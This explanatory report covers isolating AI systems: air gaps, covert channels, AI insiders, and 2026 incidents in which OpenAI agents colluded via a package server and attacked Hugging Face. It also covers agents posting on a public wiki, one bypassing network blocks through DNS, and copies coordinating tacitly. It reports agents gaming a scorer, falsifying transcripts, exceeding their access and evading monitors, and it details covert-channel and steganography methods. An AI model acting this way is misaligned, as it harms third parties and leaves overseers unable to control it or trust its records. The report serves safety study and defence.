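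The classic case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, which travelled on portable media to the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, and damaged centrifuges. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) notes that the worm's code carried valid-looking signatures, which helped it onto well-protected industrial controllers. Its makers also changed it several times while it was in use. Each new version had to cross the gap separately, and a defender who has discovered the first delivery may block the route for the second.

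This dependence on its makers was a weakness that an AI attacker might not share. Conventional malware behind an air gap can do only what its makers foresaw, unless they can send it new orders. The worm that Guan and colleagues built uses the computers it has captured to plan its attacks, so it could keep adapting without contact. A model with 4 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 8 gigabytes and fits easily on a cheap memory stick. It is uncertain whether a model that small could do much damage in an unfamiliar industrial network.

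Running an AI system behind an air gap also means bringing in a new kind of file, the model's weights. An engineer can at least read the source code of an ordinary update or compare it with the previous version. A weights file consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will behave. Staff can confirm that the file is the one the developer sent, but not that nobody tampered with the training data to make the model behave harmfully. They therefore can't give the most important file entering the network the "reliable human review" in NIST's second usage.

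### Heat, sound, light and radio

Computers give off heat, noise, light and radio waves, and a program can vary these to send a message. Researchers have built many such channels. They are covert channels in Lampson's sense, except that the signal passes through the surroundings instead of a shared machine. *COVID-bit* (2022) places their use late in an attack, after the attacker has crossed the gap, spread through the network and collected information, so they let a hostile program that is already inside communicate but don't help it get in.

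The channels differ greatly in speed. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists earlier results for several of them. The slowest carries 1 to 8 bits an hour, through heat that a nearby computer measures, and the fastest carries 1,000 bits a second, through changes in current that a sensor detects on the power line. The paper also demonstrates a new channel, in which a program signals by controlling the computer's USB devices. A phone charging from the computer received 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second, and an observer who can see a USB mouse could receive 1 bit a second. The program needed administrator rights, and some combinations of computer and device produced no usable signal. The computer might also show notifications, or the mouse might visibly stop working.

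Light can be faster. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reports up to 4,000 bits a second from a hard drive's activity light if the receiver has a clear view of it. Sound can connect isolated machines to each other. In a 2013 experiment described in *DiskFiltration* (2016), Hanspach and Goetz used sound near the upper limit of human hearing to link computers 19.7 metres apart at 20 bits a second. Two isolated AI systems in one room could in principle communicate this way if both machines had speakers and microphones, which servers seldom have.

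Most of this research concerns data leaving isolated machines, but Staat and colleagues found that radio signals can also carry data into devices that have no radio receiver, because their ordinary circuits respond weakly to the waves. All 14 embedded devices they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, showed some response. One standard circuit board received 1,000 bits a second without errors from 20 metres away, even without a line of sight, and the highest rate they report is 100,000 bits a second. The attacker must already have a program running on the device and know its hardware. The tests covered only small devices, so they don't show that the method would work on the servers that run large models.

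### A terabyte or a short message

The damage a slow channel can do depends on how much data the attacker needs to send. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits a second would take 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 254 years. At the same rate, a message of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each, or 16,000 bits, would take 16 seconds.

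| Channel and source | Highest reported rate | 2,000-character message | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (Choi and colleagues) | 8 bits an hour | 83 days | 114 million years |
| USB device control (Choi and colleagues) | 1 bit a second | 4.4 hours | 254,000 years |
| Near-ultrasonic sound (*DiskFiltration*) | 20 bits a second | 13 minutes | 12,700 years |
| Current on the power line (Choi and colleagues) | 1,000 bits a second | 16 seconds | 254 years |
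| Hard-drive light (*LED-it-GO*) | 4,000 bits a second | 4 seconds | 63 years |

These times assume that the channel runs uninterrupted at its best laboratory rate and that nobody notices, so real transfers would probably take longer. They also depend on the amount of data. An 8-gigabyte model would take about two years at 1,000 bits a second, which is slow but conceivable. A 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes even at 1 bit a second.

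*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about large groups of AI computers whose only permitted links pass through a monitoring device. It describes blocking every last bit as probably futile. The computers could still do forbidden work in secret and signal only the result, through the timing or order of their messages or by hiding information in a model's normal output. They could also ignore certain requests and make the silence look like a hardware fault.

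Information hidden in normal output can also cross an air gap, even one shielded against radio and sound, because staff carry the output across themselves. Suppose an isolated AI writes a report of 100 sentences and can choose between two equally natural wordings in each. Its choices can encode 100 bits, and a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the report.

An air gap protects large files well, such as model weights or an archive of designs. It also stops an outside AI from probing the system directly, as the agent that attacked Perplexity did many thousands of times. It protects passwords and keys less well once a hostile program is inside, and it can't guarantee that every short instruction is kept out. Such an instruction is a more serious risk for AI agents than for older software, because an agent can turn one sentence into a long series of actions.

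### Who runs AI behind air gaps

Governments have the strongest reasons to run AI this way, since their classified networks were isolated long before they had language models. In 2024, Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. Google has since offered its Gemini models on a version of its cloud that customers can run fully disconnected. Robert Gilman, who sells data systems to the US military for the software company Cloudera, says in ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments* that intelligence teams already run language models on classified data inside such networks. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* describes US agencies placing models on classified networks and in remote regions where connections may fail.

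Neither article gives numbers, and both present the practice from the industry's side. The customers they describe mainly want to prevent data leaks or keep working when a connection fails. Protection from hostile AI is a side effect, and it works only against AI systems outside the air gap. An air-gapped cloud may hold thousands of machines that communicate freely, so one hijacked agent inside it could reach many peers.

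Protecting the weights themselves needs still more isolation. In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described five security levels. The first is meant to stop amateur attackers, and the fifth to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. For the fifth, they call for completely isolated networks for training and research, special hardware that answers requests without releasing the weights, and physical limits on how much data can pass between the weights and the outside world. They expect these measures to take years of further investment.

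An owner can limit how fast data leaves a system so that its most valuable file is too big to steal quickly but the service stays useful. Suppose the owner restricts a model's only outgoing line to 1 million bits a second. The line can still carry 125,000 characters of answers every second, enough for hundreds of users at once, but a thief would need 93 days to move a terabyte through it, even with no users competing for the line. The system has no air gap, however, and short secrets can still leave almost instantly.

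### An AI on the inside

CISA defines an insider threat as an entity with authorised access that could harm a system by destroying, disclosing or changing data, or by denying service. An AI agent that the owner has installed fits that definition, as an employee does. It might have learned harmful behaviour in training, or it might read an instruction planted in a file that someone carried in. If an instruction in a supplier's drawing hijacked the manufacturer's isolated design system, the air gap would keep the system from sending the designs out, but it could still make a shelf bracket a millimetre too thin in every plan it touched.

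In a conference speech reported by Computertrends, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan therefore proposes keeping AI out of the most critical networks. His proposal covers systems whose capture could endanger many lives, such as power grids, waterworks, air traffic control, emergency dispatch and weapons control, as well as national payments. The first of its two rules is that nothing may enter from outside. These networks would run on dedicated lines, and any data that has to leave would go through a data diode. The US nuclear regulator already requires a diode or an air gap around reactor safety systems.

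The second rule is that operators may not install AI inside the network. Vaughan objects to products that offer agents for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure, and to products that link control rooms to office systems so that AI can analyse the data. An AI outside the network could read the plant's data through a one-way link, but could not operate a valve. Vaughan draws on joint advice from CISA and the National Security Agency, which recommends sending operating data to a separate AI system.

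Vaughan favours isolation mainly because engineers already know how to limit what a model can reach, whereas nobody knows when researchers will be able to make models trustworthy. An operator can also disconnect its own network without waiting for a law or a treaty. Vaughan concedes that isolation did not stop Stuxnet and will not stop an intelligence service with an agent inside the plant. But he thinks it prevents a machine from stumbling into an attack, so that attacking again requires a person, a plan and physical presence. This is a good argument for isolation in cases like the incidents at Anthropic, where models did stumble into real systems. It is less convincing for malware that carries its own model, because that malware needs a person only to deliver it.

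Vaughan also accepts that disconnection is inconvenient. In 2021, an attack on the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, stopped deliveries even though the attackers had not touched the pipeline's controls. He concludes that operators should isolate only the systems that could cause physical harm. But the attack also shows that an isolated control system can be undamaged and still useless if the business depends on connected systems.

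The harder objection is that if a hostile AI did get across the gap, operators who had followed Vaughan's second rule would face it with slower tools. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy warns that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover from it. He wants defenders to use AI to find and close weaknesses first. TechTarget's *Wake up to machine-speed AI threats* likewise argues that people can't patch fast enough by themselves, and describes companies running defensive AI inside their own systems to investigate alarms and write fixes.

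Much of the defensive work can be done outside the isolated network, though. The operator can keep a copy of its software on a separate network, let an AI search that copy for weaknesses, and have engineers test the repairs and carry them in. But this arrangement can't provide a response within minutes to an intruder that is already inside. The choice depends on whether a hostile AI is more likely to get in from outside or to be the one that the operator installed, and nobody has published figures that would settle this. For a small waterworks, which can fall back on hand-operated valves and conventional alarms, Vaughan's rule seems the better choice. A national power grid would benefit more from a fast defender, but the damage would also be greater if that defender turned hostile.

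An operator that installs an agent can at least test whether it stops when told to. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that agents in critical infrastructure get no access until they pass a "stand-down drill". In the drill, the organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. It has to test them together, because agents that stop when tested alone may not stop as a group. The drill would be particularly useful behind an air gap, where the developer can't switch off a misbehaving model from outside.

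### The price of disconnection

Every repair has to wait for the next delivery. If the manufacturer carries patches to its press controllers every 90 days, a flaw stays open for an average of 45 days after the supplier has published the patch, plus the time for testing. Weekly deliveries would cut the average to three and a half days, but each delivery is also a chance to infect the software, and there would be 52 a year instead of four. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in something hostile (an invented figure), the yearly risk would rise from 0.4 to about 5 per cent. Simonovich expects suppliers to drop support for many older versions while they issue patches faster for the rest, which would make long intervals between deliveries more dangerous.

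The owner of an isolated network also loses outside help in noticing trouble. Anthropic normally runs its public models with monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. A developer can't monitor a model on a network it can't reach, so the owner has to. Outsiders sometimes notice what a victim has missed. Of the three organisations that Claude broke into, Anthropic had made contact with two by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

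Finally, the model on an air-gapped system becomes outdated. David Mayer, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told IT Brew that such a system has to work with only the data it has. It also has to use the model version its owner last installed. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But if newer models do get better at recognising such situations and resisting planted instructions, an isolated network will be slow to benefit and will keep running an older model that is easier to turn against it.

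## Keeping instances of one model apart, and the OpenAI incident of 2026

An air gap does not separate the instances running behind it from one another, so a developer that runs thousands of copies of one model also has to keep the copies apart. OpenAI had tried to do this, but in July 2026 about 700 of its agents jointly attacked another company.

### Why developers run instances separately

OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. For some tasks, it gives them a collaboration tool that lets one agent pass part of its work to others. Otherwise, each agent works alone in its own sandbox.

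One reason to keep instances apart is that a developer learns little from a test unless the runs are independent. If 100 instances attempt the same task separately and 20 solve it, the developer can estimate the model's success rate at about 20 per cent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If one instance solves the task and passes the solution to the other 99, the developer measures a success rate of 100 per cent but learns only that at least one of the 100 instances could solve the task without help.

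Even a weak correlation between runs greatly reduces how much the developer learns from them. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 1,200 runs with a correlation of 0.05, that is about 20 independent runs.

When an agent copies a peer's answer during training, the harm can continue after the run ends. If the run succeeds, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat what it did. This reinforces the copying, so later instances are more likely to copy too.

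Separation also limits the damage that one hijacked copy can do, as with the manufacturer's forty purchasing agents.

Finally, separation makes oversight simpler. A monitor can judge an isolated agent from its transcript, the record of what it read, reasoned and did. Once agents exchange messages, the reason for an action in one transcript may be in another, and agents can divide a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the incident that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into a route that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately.

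### One shared service and 719,400 pairs

A group of n instances contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 purchasing agents form 780 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. The developer doesn't have to block communication between each pair individually, because separate sandboxes start with no connections between them. But agents need software and files, and it is convenient to supply these from a single service. If every agent can leave a change there that the others can see, 1,200 connections to that service let all 719,400 pairs communicate.

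OpenAI's agents got their software from a package server, which stores programs and supplies them on request. OpenAI ran its own copy of a commercial product, Artifactory, and had installed it partly as an isolation measure, so that the server would fetch packages from the internet and the sandboxes wouldn't have to. But every sandbox that used the server could reach a machine with internet access, and many of them logged in to it with the same credentials. The boundary around the agents and the boundaries between them both depended on this one server.

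A shared service can become an unintended channel, a path that carries information although nobody provided it for that purpose. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe one in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the package server let agents see which packages others had fetched, even before any of them communicated on purpose. Lampson's confined program could signal through the same kind of visible side effect, by opening and closing a file.

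A shared service helps the defender in one respect, because one server is far easier to watch or close than 719,400 separate links. But the defender has to know that the server is a channel.

### From a note in May to an outage in July

The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach them through the package server, failed, and left a file there by accident. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. At this stage the agents were using the login OpenAI had given them and didn't need to break into anything.

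By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from this improvised message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security alarm went off the next day, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

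Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it crashed. Staff who investigated the outage found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the server offline, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weakness that had allowed the administrator access, and brought a rebuilt server into service on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. Other employees had noticed the board twice by then, but the leaders handling the outage were unaware of it and its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

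### The channel returns

By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up two new message boards on the rebuilt server. The agent that started the second, which became the main one, didn't know about the first. One likely reason the agents did this so quickly is that the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board was open and had learned to look for peers. Rebuilding the server deleted the messages but would not have removed that habit from the model's weights.

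The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack were instances of the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

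Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they organised large projects to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could simply have handed in the flags, and nothing they did afterwards earned them extra marks.

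One of these projects led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into the company's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the units that process its datasets, taken internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code. About 700 agents took part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90 per cent of them joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

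Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, the day after an alarm about unusual use of credentials. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's research machines.

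During those last days, a different unreleased model, in a separate run, found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Separate sandboxes had not kept later agents from reaching what earlier ones left behind, so a developer has to clear away such material between runs as well as block live messages.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered to run these, sometimes under pressure, so that the others could learn from the results. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. But the agents also duplicated work and blocked each other's projects,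 so counting 700 participants overstates how well they cooperated.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident. Agents cheated to gain rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

The evidence about persistence is the clearest. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, can't be solved through the specified weakness. If they are right, models must have solved some of the other 700 tasks another way.

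An agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for help and little to lose by breaking the rules. A developer could weaken that motive by removing broken tasks, or by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports that a task can't be done, though any channel between instances would stay open.

Agents also participated in the message board more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Some were allowed far more than any customer can buy. This may be partly because an agent that works for longer has more chances to find the board. The result therefore suggests that short tests will miss this behaviour, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes an agent less obedient.

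OpenAI then searched the records of one training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit spread from tasks in which it had rewarded agents for using the official collaboration tool. If so, teaching agents to work together on some tasks makes it harder to keep them apart on others.

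The agents also trusted each other's instructions too readily. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, but another then set a six-minute deadline and wrote that it should go ahead. This fits the finding in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that models carry out malicious requests when a peer agent makes them. Isolation had protected the agents from this weakness until they found the board.

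OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, whereas the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that many agents continued after they had the right flag, which supports the investigators' explanation. If they are right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

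These agents ran without many of the controls in OpenAI's public products. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software of those products reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the manufacturer bought its agents from OpenAI, it would probably face a much smaller risk. However, OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the incident, and even a rate a hundred times lower can produce failures across millions of runs.

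### The limits of METR's investigation

The figures for the main board come from outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, who worked on terms set by OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises and studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the May message board, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the safeguards and repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

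The investigators needed that access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 per cent of the attackers also ran on. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they can't rule out that it did, and they point out that it had just been reading about agents that colluded.

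The counts are more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives. To check how complete their collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the main board. Motives are harder to check because people had to rely on summaries, which may make the agents seem better coordinated or more innocent than they were.

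In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record so that it showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with altered transcripts unless the two statements refer to different records. A developer that relies on transcripts to detect broken isolation has to keep them where agents can't change them.

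### Messages on a forgotten wiki

An unintended channel can belong to someone other than the developer. The website collusion.wiki, made by independent researchers, documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public sites. Most were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the past decade.

The agents had to look up facts online, usually to answer five questions in a row. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. They were allowed to read the web but not write to it, yet they found a way to write to the wiki. They used it to share answers, predict the next questions and exchange ways around their restrictions. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a message could save them a lot of work. Giving each agent different questions would have removed part of that benefit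 without changing the network.

According to Willison's timeline, agents began leaving links on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator removed some of them on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when they noticed the moderator deleting pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers had several reasons to attribute the posts to OpenAI. Agents used names that referred to the company, and 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, a day before the posts stopped. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it.

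The researchers call their findings preliminary. They could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They counted more than 3,700 names, but the agents chose these themselves, so the number of agents may differ. They also believe this group of agents was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Other finds are less certain. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company ran the agents. One site was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which had close to 30 edits between May and July, according to Fortune (2026).

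OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks. The wiki case weakens this explanation, because its agents developed a similar habit while doing ordinary web research. However, the two groups of agents may have had similar training, so the two cases are weaker evidence about other developers' models. Wijk and colleagues do mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

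### OpenAI's repairs

In the days after 20 July, OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes, removed the package server from that environment and shut down the research model. In August it set out longer-term repairs. High-risk code from a model must now run in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software and is usually harder to break out of than a container. Two separate layers restrict network access, one around the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

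The virtual machines and network layers mainly stop an agent from leaving its sandbox. The agents that started the board in May didn't need to leave theirs, because they wrote notes on a server OpenAI had let them use. Of these three repairs, only the work on shared services directly addresses that kind of message. The simplest version would give each agent a read-only set of packages, with no visible record of what other agents request. This would use more storage and be less convenient, and agents on long projects would still need somewhere private to save their files.

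Two network layers help greatly if they fail independently. If each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a gap, the chance that both do is 0.01 per cent. But a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake that affects both, such as staff adding an exception to each for the same service, raises the total risk about fifty times, to about 0.5 per cent. A developer therefore has to look for shared exceptions as well as add layers.

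OpenAI also added tripwires and automated tests that try to break its controls. Its monitors now cover agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and evaluation runs. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

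### The incident of 20 September

Such a test came within a month. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to find information about the writer of a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web instead of live access. When its searches failed, the agent looked for a way to reach the internet. The network blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the service that translates website names into addresses could still reach the internet. The agent used that service to send the chatbot a test question, got a correct answer, and then sent 18 more questions.

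Only one agent was involved, and it exchanged no messages with other instances of the model. But the cause was similar, because OpenAI had again closed the obvious route and left open a supporting service that the sandbox needed. The agent broke the rules even though, according to OpenAI, the training reward already correctly penalised this behaviour. A penalty can make a behaviour less common, but the developer still needs a barrier for when an agent does it anyway.

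Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. That is true of the protection in place on 20 September, but it applies less clearly to the full August plan, which listed some measures as still under way. OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers, either of which should close this route on its own.

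Detection had improved much more than containment. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a monitor flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
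|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using both |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to the message board | On-call staff let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff found the agents' administrator account after an outage | Staff rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluation within six hours |
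| 20 September | A monitor flagged contact with an outside service | Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the review began |

The 15 minutes may be close to a best case. OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services by the same general route, and its monitors had rated some of those cases too low. Sometimes the monitoring treated an agent's failure to get useful information as a sign that it had not reached the outside at all. Any outside contact breaks isolation, because an agent can send secrets out without getting anything useful back.

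OpenAI stopped the run, abandoned that model's training and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for models in development, some of which haven't finished their safety training. Agents in it can search stored web pages but can't reach the live internet, so they can't post on a public wiki unless they first break out. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as calling this setup the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

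Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across the boundaries between isolated tasks. OpenAI states that it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a determined group could find a harder one.

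According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

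In one of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection or a shared file they could change. They used small differences in the timing of a processor's cache, the fast memory that programs on the same chip may share. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, with the processor as the shared service. A developer can close it by giving each instance its own processor, but that becomes expensive with tens of thousands of agents. The developer could reserve separate processors for the riskiest runs, and for the others make such channels slower and watch for agents that try to use them.

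## Isolated copies that act alike without exchanging messages

Even if OpenAI closed every channel through which its agents could influence each other, down to the processor cache, agents with the same weights and similar inputs would still tend to act alike.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same input start from the same probabilities, so their outputs differ only by chance. If the model accepts a particular doctored invoice 95 per cent of the time, two copies that have never exchanged messages will both accept it about 90 per cent of the time.

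A prompt injection therefore has about the same chance of working on each of the manufacturer's forty purchasing agents if they have similar instructions and tasks. Even if that chance is 5 per cent, an attacker that sends it to all forty has an 87 per cent chance of hijacking at least one.

### Three checkers with a shared weakness

Correlated failures make extra checkers much less useful. Suppose the manufacturer has three AI checkers examine every large order, and each misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same bad order 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

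Now suppose that half of each checker's failures come from a shared cause, such as a contract clause that all three misread. The clause appears in 5 per cent of bad orders, and all three checkers miss every one of those. Each checker also misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining bad orders for unrelated reasons, but all three miss the same one in only 0.014 per cent of all bad orders. Together, the three checkers therefore miss about 5 per cent of bad orders, fifty times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would not bring the rate below 5 per cent.

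If a model always misses the same 10 per cent of bad orders, a second and third copy catch nothing that the first one missed. More generally, if a copy misses a particular bad order with probability p, two copies that examine it separately both miss it with probability p². The average of p² over all bad orders equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. So for a given average p, the more p varies from one order to another, the less a second copy adds.

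### Meeting without talking

Copies can also coordinate on purpose without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An option that stands out to everyone involved is called a focal point. For isolated AI agents, a focal point might be a file name, a time to act, or a particular wrong answer.

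Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. One version of each question asked the player simply to pick an option. Another asked it to guess a partner's choice, and the last rewarded both players if they chose the same. The researchers took the chance that two players would match and multiplied it by the number of options, so a score of 1 is what random choice would give. The Amsterdam questions produced these scores:

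| Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Guess the partner's choice | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Choose the same as the partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

The first row matters most for isolation. People who were just picking matched barely more often than chance, but models of one family matched about twice as often as chance without being told to coordinate. The Llama and Qwen scores each combine several large versions from one family, which raised the scores compared with a mixed group.

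The models were worse at finding focal points that depend on human culture. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people had to match, they overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. More reasoning did not help. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list. An owner could exploit this by showing each copy the options in a different random order, so that the first option is not the same for all of them.

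A model has more to reason from if it is told that its partner is a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models this and had them play single rounds of simple games without messages or memory. The researchers compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 0 means that the copies did as well as at the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means the best joint result, and −1 means the worst joint result.

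Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The other 11 models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Many did well when the copies had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose differently, because identical reasoning led both to the same option. Most of the small models scored below 0 in games with teams of two or three agents and three possible actions. The researchers left the two larger models out of the team games because of the cost.

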